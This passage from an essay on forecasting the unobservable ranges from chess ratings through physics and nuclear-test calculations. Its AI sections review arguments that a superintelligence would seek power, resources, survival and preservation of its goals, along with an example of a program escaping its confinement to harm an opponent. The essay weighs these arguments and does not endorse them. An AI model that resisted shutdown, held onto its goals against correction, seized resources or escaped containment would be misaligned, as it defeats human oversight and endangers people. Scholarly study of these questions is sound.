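where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. The club player's forecast of the next move may meanwhile stay at 5% for each of the 20 options. If we ignore draws, a forecaster who gives the stronger player a 99% chance in games with an 800-point gap can expect a Brier score of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. So a forecaster can have excellent resolution on the result of a game and none on the moves that lead to it.

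### What the inference needs

Chess makes this look easier than it usually is, because it supplies three things that a forecaster needs:

- a known goal;
- known competence in the domain;
- a domain whose possible outcomes we can describe.

The more capable an agent is, the more predicting its results depends on knowing its goal. Suppose there is an even chance that someone has secretly set the stronger program to lose. With an 800-point rating lead, its expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.5, and making the program stronger would not raise it. A very capable agent gets what it wants, so a forecaster who is unsure of its goal is just as unsure of the result. The goal matters less with a weak agent, which fails at most things whatever it wants.

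Elo ratings estimate chess players' competence from a long record of games, but nobody has such a record for an agent that has never acted. Competence also helps only where skill can affect the outcome. In noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence could only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

When several capable agents compete, the formula depends on the difference between their ratings. Two equally rated programs each have an expected score of 0.5 against the other, even if both are 2,000 points stronger than the club player. She knows that both are trying to win and are superb at it, but she can't predict which will succeed. She can still predict that neither will leave a queen undefended for nothing. When agents are evenly matched, then, an observer can't forecast which will get its way but can still forecast some of their behavior.

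The third condition fails in a more complicated way. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can use facts we do not know to find strategies we would not recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Its example is an eleventh-century household that wants a cooler house. The family would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the physics that explains why it works. They could still predict that someone who was skilled enough and wanted the house cool would cool it, even though they could not describe how.

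They could not predict the air conditioner's other effects, such as the demand for electricity. In a similar example from Arbital, a program that seems confined to noughts and crosses might use its own transistors as a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. An observer could correctly predict that the program would not lose and still be wrong that its opponent would go home unhurt. Options we have not imagined do not undermine a forecast that an agent will achieve its goal, but they do undermine forecasts of side effects and forecasts that something is beyond the agent's reach.

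The most obvious thing we don't know about a superintelligence that does not exist yet is its goal. There are two main proposals for making predictions without knowing it.

### Means that suit almost any goal

Explorers who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could infer that it moved electrical energy efficiently, even if they didn't know the machine's purpose. Similarly, the thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds this thesis in the work of Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who both expected a superintelligence with unknown desires to try to survive, keep its desires as they are, improve itself and acquire resources. Surviving and having more computers would probably help an agent whether it wants to calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips.

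Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both theses are true, we cannot infer a superintelligence's goals from its intelligence, but we can still predict some of what it will do.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals from the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Bostrom's definition combines the two, but only the second is a forecast. Thorstad is sure that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow gives an example that doesn't involve morality. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he would rather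 have the time it would take.

People often reply that a superintelligence could get resources at too little cost to deter it. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires. The reply works better for costs measured in time or energy, which a more capable agent could reduce, but it still assumes that the agent does not strongly object to the means.

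Someone can predict that an agent will want more resources without predicting how much it will take or from whom. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. It follows an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, with each later step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power that a state *s* gives the agent as

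POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore how well an agent starting in *s* could do on average across the goals it might have.

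Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down must stay in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Turner and colleagues' main results concern what an optimal agent does for "most" reward functions. They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything a second action leads to, plus something more, and the agent can reach each region only through its own action. Then the first action is optimal in at least as many of the shuffles as the second.

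Suppose an agent that cares only about the long run must choose between a shutdown state and a room with two states, in either of which it can stay for good. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by entering the room. If the room had 99 such states, entering it would be the better choice in 99% of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. A player who dies is stuck on a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

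The theorems cover optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds with the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that agents trained on complex tasks are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. In the original paper, the step from keeping options open to taking resources from others is a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues state that nobody yet understands formally when one agent's power-seeking disempowers the rest.

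Thorstad argues that we can learn little from the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Adding such a network would then be an easy way to make agents harmless. A critic could object that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but this concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

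Dreamland exposes a weakness that also affected Nielsen's test of predictability. The answer changes when someone divides the same possibilities more finely. A partial defence is that the thousands of ways a Pac-Man game can continue differ in ways that many goals could depend on, whereas the sheep do not. But we can't say which differences matter without knowing something about the agent's goals, and the counting was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

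Thorstad's other objection is that the shuffles are not equally likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options would multiply the shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that some shuffles may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they suspect it may be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. How hard it is depends on how agents get their goals, which the theorems do not cover.

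### Random desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we could then predict. He assumes that the value we expect Sia to place on a world is the same for every possible world, that she is as likely to value a world above that level by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and that learning how much she values some worlds wouldn't help us predict how much she values the others.

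For any two options in a one-off decision, Gallow proves that such desires are exactly as likely to favour the first as the second. If Sia's only choice is between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, the chance that she seizes it is 50%. With three or more options, there is a small bias towards those that leave less to chance, assuming her desires follow a normal distribution. An option with many possible results is worth an average of their values to Sia, which tends to lie nearer the middle than the value of a single certain result and so comes top less often. The spread of our forecast for an option's value is proportional to √(Σ*P*²), where the *P*s are the probabilities of its possible results. This is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for two equally likely results and 0.5 for four. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of Sia choosing each of three options are about 38%,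 33% and 29%.

The bias is real but small, and Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or improving one's mind leaves less to chance. If anything, Sia would find it harder to predict her own choices after improving her mind.

Gallow finds a larger bias towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers Sia one of ten prizes each day and ends as soon as she takes one. If her desires for the prizes are independent and follow the same distribution, the first prize has a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she has a 90% chance of waiting. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive to survive. In another of his examples, Sia can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and if she plays and lives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires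 is more likely to pick up the revolver.

Gallow supports only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires lets her choose whichever of two outcomes she prefers, while changing them leads to a single outcome. If the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one is among the two available if she keeps her desires.

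In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence in response to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

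On this account, survival is a gain in power. A dead agent has only one lottery, the one that results from doing nothing, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Gallow would not accept that the two are the same, because in the decisions he considers most realistic, an agent may care about how a result comes about as well as the result. Being dead and sitting idle then count as different worlds, and neither position's options include the other's. The dispute depends partly on whether goals concern only the final state of the world. Tarsney's model fits an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips well, but it fits badly if the agent also cares about keeping its promises.

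Tarsney is modest about what his results predict. Almost every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others, so one position seldom includes the other. He also tries a looser ranking, in which one position ranks at least as high as another if it includes a copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled. This ranking covers more cases, but it shows only that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one. In many situations, no measure of power that works for random goals ranks the options. He expects convergence to be a better guide to agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense, because a position from which an agent could bring about almost anything includes nearly everything that a weaker position offers.

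Sharadin makes a more basic complaint in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments for convergence need an account of what promoting a goal means, and he finds that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous versions of the thesis. Tarsney's framework does contain such an account, since his agents maximise expected utility, but he admits that this is a substantial assumption.

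Instrumental convergence is therefore a weak substitute for knowing an agent's goal. It gives a forecaster reason to expect that a very capable agent will keep its options open when it can do so without giving up much. But she can't infer from it how likely the agent is to take what belongs to others, because that depends on what else the agent cares about.

### The track hypothesis

Bostrom's track hypothesis of 1998 replaces the unknown goal with a short list of values that the creators of the first superintelligence might give it, each with its own track and end state. The probability of any feature *X* of the later world is then

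p(*X*) = Σ p(*v*) · p(*X*|*v*),

where *v* runs over the values that influential people might plausibly hold at the time. Within each term the goal is known, so the forecaster can reason as she does about Deep Blue.

The hypothesis has a more realistic view of where goals come from than random sampling does. Bostrom did not find a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches implausible, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Gallow also thinks it's fair to say that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary.

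Training can still go wrong, and researchers have collected examples since 1998. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when it came to places with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then stripped the forest when its surroundings changed. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that one trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

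That may be right about gross mistakes, but a maximiser can turn a tiny error in its values into an enormous error in the outcome. Suppose the creators value two uses of matter at 1.00 and 0.99 per tonne, and the superintelligence ends up valuing them at 1.00 and 1.01. If neither use becomes less valuable as more matter goes into it, the creators would want all the matter put to the first use, but the superintelligence would put it all to the second. With diminishing returns, it would divide the matter between the two uses, and a small error would change the division only slightly. So the track hypothesis gives precise predictions for values without diminishing returns, and those are the values for which a copying error does the most damage.

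Such predictions also require the agent's values to last. Bostrom held that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and that people who expect it to rebel for some worthier purpose assume it has a human psychology. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This may show that such an agent is not irrational, but a forecaster wants to know what the agent will choose while it still has the old goal. If it chooses by comparing the futures that would follow, Gallow's calculation suggests that it will more often keep the goal. If it chooses some other way, its goals could drift.

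Finally, a track needs one set of values in control. If several superintelligences with different values share the world, they may compromise or fight, and the result need not resemble the end state of any one track. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent agents, but he did not argue for this in his comment. Someone might assign a probability of 0.8 to each of four conditions, given the ones before it: a single agent is in control, it has a faithful copy of its creators' values, those values last, and she has guessed them correctly. Her description of the end state then has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Most people would find 0.8 generous for the guess about values, since it means forecasting what the most influential people will care about at an unknown date.

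Bostrom made one prediction that does not require choosing between tracks. He expected the superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This is an argument from instrumental convergence, made fourteen years before he defined that thesis in a 2012 paper, and it depends on the assumption that the goal is open-ended. An agent that wants as much pleasure as possible in the universe can use every star it can reach. But in another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and travelling to other stars would delay the delivery.

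## What physics infers about places and times no one can observe

Physicists describe the inside of a black hole in some detail, although no one outside can observe it. Until 2012, most of them thought that a person falling in would notice nothing odd at the event horizon. Writers who compare the arrival of superintelligence to an event horizon usually mean that nobody on this side can know what lies beyond it, which is not how physicists treat real ones.

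### Inside a black hole

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, treats the horizon of a black hole as an ordinary piece of space. Gravity stretches a person who falls in, but at the horizon of a very heavy black hole the stretching is too weak to feel. No instrument she carries can detect the crossing, because whether a place lies on the horizon depends on where light from it goes later. Once inside, she can no more avoid moving towards the centre than she can avoid moving towards tomorrow. If the black hole has mass *M* and does not rotate, the theory gives her at most

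πG*M*/c³

before she gets there, where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. That is about 15 microseconds for a black hole with the Sun's mass, and about a minute for one as heavy as the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

Someone who fell into a black hole could test what general relativity predicts about the inside, but couldn't report the result to anyone outside. Physicists accept the prediction because the theory's equations relate the curvature of spacetime at each point to the matter and energy there, whether or not light from that point ever gets out. They have tested the same equations on the orbits of planets and on clocks, which run slower where gravity is stronger. Anyone who thinks the inside is different has to add a law that takes effect at a boundary no local measurement can detect.

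Almheiri, Marolf and colleagues (2012), in *Black Holes*, gave a reason to doubt even the uneventful crossing. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off faint radiation and slowly evaporate. Almheiri and colleagues argued that three widely held beliefs about an evaporating black hole cannot all be true:

- the radiation as a whole preserves the information about what fell in;
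- known physics holds everywhere outside the horizon, except within a microscopic distance of it;
- a person who falls in meets nothing unusual at the horizon.

The conflict is over entanglement, in which two quantum systems share a state that neither has alone. A particle that is fully entangled with one partner cannot also be fully entangled with another. Once a black hole has given off more than half of the radiation it can, any newly emitted particle B must be entangled with the earlier radiation A if information survives. But for the horizon to seem like empty space to someone falling through it, B must be entangled with a partner C just inside.

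The contradiction shows up in an inequality that every quantum system obeys,

S(AB) + S(BC) ≥ S(B) + S(ABC),

where S is entropy, which is zero for a system in a fully definite quantum state. An uneventful horizon means that B and C together are in such a state, so S(BC) is 0 and S(ABC) equals S(A). The inequality then requires S(AB) to be at least S(A) + S(B). In an old black hole, however, each new particle lowers the total entropy of the radiation, so S(AB) must be less than S(A). If S(A) is 10 and S(B) is 1, the uneventful horizon needs S(AB) to be at least 11, while the survival of information needs it to be below 10.

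Almheiri and colleagues thought the most conservative resolution was perhaps that the traveller burns up at the horizon, in what they called a firewall, because the alternatives seemed to require new physics well outside the black hole. One early objection was that nobody could make the measurement behind the paradox, because decoding the early radiation might take a quantum computer longer than the black hole lasts. Almheiri and colleagues answered with a version of the thought experiment that replaces the early radiation with a separate collection of particles, giving the observer as much time as she needs. They also suspected that the problem could arise before the black hole is old, after about a millisecond for one with the Sun's mass, though they left the timing open.

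The firewall argument relies on the same kind of inference as the description it contradicts. General relativity has passed its tests outside black holes, so physicists extend it inwards. Quantum theory has also passed its tests, but extending it to the same place gives a different answer. An inference from a tested law is therefore only as reliable as the search for other tested laws that apply to the same case. That search can be slow, and physicists took nearly four decades after Hawking's calculation to state the conflict this clearly.

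### Different universes with the same views

Even with no black hole in the way, an observer cannot see the whole universe. At any moment, she can have received signals only from her past light cone, the set of events from which light or something slower could have reached her by then. The philosopher David Malament conjectured in 1977 that almost any spacetime has a counterpart that differs from it overall but gives every observer the same view. JB Manchak proved this in 2009. *Determinism and general relativity* (2020) explains that the only exceptions are spacetimes that can be surveyed in full from one point, and that all of these contain paths that lead back into their own past.

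*Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026) describes the clothesline construction. This takes a series of light cones that together cover a spacetime, copies each one, and connects the copies in a row with stretches of other spacetime, like washing on a line. Every observer in the original spacetime has a twin in the new one whose past is exactly like hers. The joins lie outside the twins' view, so nothing they observe can reveal that they live in a different universe.

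The twins also obey the same laws, since the theorems let us keep any local properties fixed, including Einstein's equations, and change only the overall structure. For example, the same work shows that every spacetime is indistinguishable from one with no cosmic time function, a rule that assigns each event a time so that causes always come before their effects. So no observation could establish that all events in the universe can be ordered in this way.

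Even an observer who knew the geometry of her entire past light cone could not work out the global structure. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) therefore argues that the practical objection that nobody knows this geometry makes the result stronger.

*On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) reports the philosopher John Norton's sceptical conclusion that we are at a loss to justify our shared preference for the reasonable spacetime over its gerrymandered twin. It doesn't help to say that patterns usually continue. An observer in the reasonable spacetime may notice that light arrives each year from slightly further away and that the newly visible regions always resemble the old ones, but her counterpart in the gerrymandered one has noticed exactly the same thing.

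The best reply is to assume the cosmological principle, which says that the universe is much the same everywhere on the largest scales. That excludes clotheslines, whose joins would have to lie just where nobody can see them. This is a sensible way to do science, and cosmologists today worry more about other gaps in their evidence. But the reply adds a premise that the observations don't supply, and Norton could still ask why a simpler universe is more likely to be the real one. Under the theorems, physicists can still say how a rock would fall in a region they will never see, provided the laws hold there, but they can't learn from observation how all the regions fit together.

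### Astronomers with nothing left to see

Krauss and Scherrer (2007), in *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, describe a less contrived case than the clotheslines, in which astronomers in the far future would be wrong about things we have got right. Krauss and Scherrer assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe, keeps a constant density. Gravity then holds together the Local Group, our galaxy and its neighbours, while the expansion carries everything else away. In roughly 100 billion years, all other galaxies will have passed beyond an event horizon. Their last light will stretch and fade until nobody can detect it, and this will happen before the longest-lived stars burn out.

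The other evidence for the Big Bang would go as well:

- **Background radiation.** The faint microwaves left over from the early universe will have stretched to wavelengths of about a metre after 100 billion years, and their intensity will have fallen by a factor of about a trillion. Before the universe reaches 50 times its present age, the thin gas between the stars will block them entirely.
- **Chemical elements.** The Big Bang made helium amounting to about 25% of ordinary matter by mass. Stars will eventually raise the share to about 60%, which will swamp the original signal, and they will destroy most of the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) that now gives the clearest evidence. The distant gas clouds in which astronomers measure deuterium today will be out of sight.
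- **Theory.** Future physicists could rediscover general relativity from the motions of planets. But Einstein's equations imply an expanding or contracting universe only if matter is spread evenly through it, and these physicists would see one galaxy surrounded by emptiness.

Krauss and Scherrer conclude that such astronomers would believe in a static "island universe", much as astronomers did around 1900. Dark energy would outweigh matter within their horizon by about a trillion to one, but they would not know it existed.

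They could still set limits on their galaxy's age. The oldest stars would give a minimum, and the time stars need to make all the helium would give a maximum. They would know that their galaxy had a beginning, though probably not that it began with a Big Bang.

Vinge's science-fiction writers felt that a wall stood in their way, but these astronomers would see clear, empty space, and their theory would fit every measurement they could make. They would wrongly infer that nothing lies beyond what they can see. A careful astronomer might point out that an expanding universe also fits the data. After all, the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter proposed a model of the universe that he took to be static but that turned out to describe an expanding one. But she would have no evidence for the expansion, and her colleagues could reasonably ask why they should take it seriously. With skill and care,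 the astronomers could form well-founded beliefs about the questions their evidence bears on, but they still wouldn't know which questions those are.

We can't assume that we are better placed, either. Krauss and Scherrer point out that observers living when the universe was a tenth of its present age could not have detected the effects of dark energy. We happen to live when both the expansion and dark energy are detectable, but other equally important evidence may have disappeared before anyone could observe it.

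The paper described the future galaxy as a merger of the Milky Way with Andromeda and assumed that the density of dark energy is constant. Astronomers have since questioned both claims, but the paper's argument depends only on the second.

### Will Andromeda hit the Milky Way?

Astronomers have known for over a century that the Andromeda galaxy is approaching ours. Whether it will hit depends on how fast it is moving sideways, which astronomers couldn't measure directly until they had the Hubble Space Telescope. In *The M31 Velocity Vector. III*, van der Marel, Besla and colleagues (2012) used a sideways speed of about 17 kilometres per second, low enough to be consistent with a head-on approach. They predicted a merger in about 5.9 billion years and called the calculation "entirely deterministic". They left out the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, because they expected it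 to move away for billions of years and to have little effect.

*Apocalypse When?* (Sawala, Delhomelle and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025) puts the chance that the Milky Way and Andromeda will not merge within 10 billion years at close to 50%. The team used a newer measurement of Andromeda's sideways speed, about 76 kilometres per second, and simulated the future thousands of times, varying the starting values within their measurement errors. With only the two big galaxies in the model, slightly under half the runs ended in a merger. Adding M33, a companion of Andromeda, raised the share to about two thirds. Adding the Large Magellanic Cloud instead lowered it to just over a third, because that galaxy pulls the Milky Way out of the plane in which it and Andromeda move. With all four galaxies, the share was just over half. ESA/Hubble's *Hubble casts doubt on certainty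 of galactic collision* (2025) puts the chance of a head-on collision in 4 to 5 billion years at only about 2%.

Sawala and colleagues write that earlier forecasts had considered only the most likely values. That is a little unfair to van der Marel and colleagues, who also varied their starting values, though they centered them on a much lower sideways speed and left out one important galaxy.

The forecast has since moved back toward a merger. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System*, ran the same kind of model after correcting a systematic error in the measurements from the Gaia space telescope. They put Andromeda's sideways speed at about 47 kilometres per second and the chance of a merger within 10 billion years at 90%. The Large Magellanic Cloud's pull now makes a merger more likely, because the corrected measurements change the estimated tilt of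 the two large galaxies' orbital plane, and so the direction of the pull relative to it. Across the range of motions within two standard errors of their best estimate, the chance of a merger runs from 64.7% to 100%. They estimate that settling the question would require measurements three to four times more precise.

The probability went from near certainty to about a half and then to 90% in fourteen years, although the forecasts all used the same law of gravity. Swings that large are evidence of overconfidence. A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is 99% sure of a merger, she can therefore give at most a 2% chance that evidence will ever bring her down to 50%. The 2012 forecast allowed for errors in what it included but not for the possibility that it had left something out.

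### The fate of the universe

Forecasts of how the universe will end depend on dark energy. If its density stays constant, the universe will expand forever and distant galaxies will disappear, as Krauss and Scherrer describe. If dark energy fades, the expansion might slow down or even reverse. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse of the whole cosmos a "remote possibility".

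The doubts come mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Researchers use a pattern in the spacing of these galaxies as a ruler to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. DESI's second data release, in 2025, covered 14 million galaxies. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) notes that the DESI measurements fit constant dark energy on their own, and that the tension appears only when researchers combine them with other data.

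The strength of the tension depends on which other data are included. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) puts it at 3.1 standard deviations for the 2025 release combined with the background radiation, and at 2.8 to 4.2 when a catalogue of exploding stars is added, depending on the catalogue. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that updates to the catalogue that gave 4.2 have lowered that figure to between 3.2 and 3.4. If dark energy were constant, noise would produce a deviation of at least 4.2 about once in 37,000 tries, and one of at least 3.2 about once in 700. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* still finds the evidence convincing. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) is more cautious, noting that each release repeats the same test, so noise has more chances to produce a striking result.

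Live Science's *The dream has come true* reports that a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, found in January 2026 that two leading models fitted its data equally well. DESI has recorded 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Ta Nea's *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026) reports that the first papers on the full data should appear by 2027.

Even a decisive result would leave a gap. Since nobody knows what dark energy is, cosmologists usually fit a simple formula to it:

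*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*).

Here *a* is the size of the universe relative to today, and *w* is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If the density is constant, *w* is always −1. Suppose the best fit were *w*₀ = −0.8 and *w*ₐ = −0.7. By the formula, *w* would be −0.1 when the universe has doubled in size and +0.6 when it has tripled. Dark energy speeds up the expansion only while *w* is below about −1/3, so by then it would be slowing the expansion instead. This reversal comes from extending a straight line fitted to the past, and no theory predicts it. Similarly, a perfect fit to constant dark energy would show that its density has been constant so far, but a forecast of endless expansion would still have to assume that it stays constant.

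### The Sun's future in other stars

Nobody has watched the Sun grow old, but astronomers are far surer of its future than of the Milky Way's merger with Andromeda, which they predict over roughly the same stretch of time. ESA/Hubble says the warming Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years and will probably burn out in about five billion.

Astronomers are surer of the Sun's future because they can see other stars at every stage. Stars in a cluster formed together and heavier ones age faster, so a single cluster shows what stars of different masses look like at the same age. By comparing clusters of different ages, astronomers can trace how stars like the Sun swell into red giants and then shrink into white dwarfs. Physicists also understand the nuclear reactions that power the Sun, and they check their models against the neutrinos it emits. These two kinds of evidence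 support each other, so the forecast would hold even with a fair amount of error in either.

Krauss and Scherrer's astronomers would use the same methods to date their own galaxy accurately. They would be right about stars because they would have tested laws and many examples to work from. The same training and telescopes would still leave them wrong about the universe, because they would have only the assumption that it contains nothing they cannot see.

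An inference past a horizon is strong when the same law can be tested on this side of it, or when we can observe other cases that have already passed it. The inference is weak if it depends on a single untested assumption. One way to check for this is to replace an assumption with a rival that fits the same evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. For example, assuming that dark energy fades rather than stays constant may completely change the predicted fate of the universe, but it doesn't change the prediction for the Sun's next five billion years.

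Nobody has observed another civilisation go through a radical transformation, so forecasters have few examples to help them describe civilisation after one. They can still use laws that people have tested here, but forecasts of Andromeda's collision with the Milky Way show that such laws may not be enough. Gravity is as well tested as any law, and astronomers have seen many galaxies collide, yet the estimated chance of this collision has depended on Andromeda's sideways speed and on a small galaxy that an earlier forecast left out. Forecasts of what a merger would produce have changed less. Van der Marel and colleagues expected something like an elliptical galaxy, and Sawala and colleagues, who doubted that the merger would happen, expected the same result if it did.

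## Calculating what has never been tried

Forecasters must rely mostly on calculation when an event has no precedent. Nuclear physicists made two such calculations within a decade. They correctly concluded that a bomb could not set fire to the atmosphere. They also predicted the power of a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, but the bomb was about twice as powerful as they expected.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

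During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. They concluded that it would not, but at the first test, in July 1945, the flash was so large and lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought it had happened.

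Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. By then they were also considering hydrogen bombs, which nobody had built.

The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. It loses energy mainly through radiation, because hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes without keeping the surroundings hot. The three physicists therefore compared how fast fusion would release energy at each temperature with how fast the electrons would radiate it.

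Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres), as if every collision that got close enough set off a reaction. When experimenters fired neutrons at nitrogen, the effective target area was only about an eighth of a barn even at its peak. The three also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of this energy heated the air on the spot.

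Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and near 10 MeV, or about 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and in such a large volume the losses would grow, because escaping radiation would keep colliding with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

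The conclusion held because the three physicists needed only a reaction rate that was almost certainly too high, not the true one. If nitrogen nuclei react with each other a sixteenth as readily as the physicists assumed, the real margin is sixteen times wider.

They still mentioned a remote chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Countries have since exploded bombs of up to about 50 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) without igniting the air. These explosions confirm the conclusion for those bombs, but they don't confirm every step of the argument.

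### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll. The test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons and remains the largest American nuclear test. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a best guess of 6 and a range of 4 to 8.

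According to the usual explanation, the designers misjudged the lithium-7 in the fuel. The fuel also contained lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when neutrons strike it. The designers supposedly expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons can make tritium from it too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this as an example of a model that failed because it was too narrow.

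Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the explanation false. When they recalculated the explosion with modern codes at Los Alamos, where they work, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its codes. The designers did know little about lithium-7, and the estimate of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But Bates and Chadwick suspect that the 1954 calculations went wrong elsewhere, perhaps in how they treated materials under extreme pressure and heat, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

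So for decades people blamed the surprise on a real gap in the designers' knowledge that did little to cause it. The same mistake is easy to make with any failed forecast, because there is nearly always something the forecaster didn't know.

The designers had also calculated an upper limit for the yield. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that the scientists running the test asked for the largest possible yield, and that the answer, sent eleven days before the test, was high enough to include the actual yield. The task force used this upper limit when protecting people and the most probable yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already set aircraft distances using his own limit of more than 15 megatons, which may have saved lives. This account is hard to reconcile with Nuclear Weapon Archive's maximum of 8 megatons, unless that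 range covers only the yields the designers thought likely.

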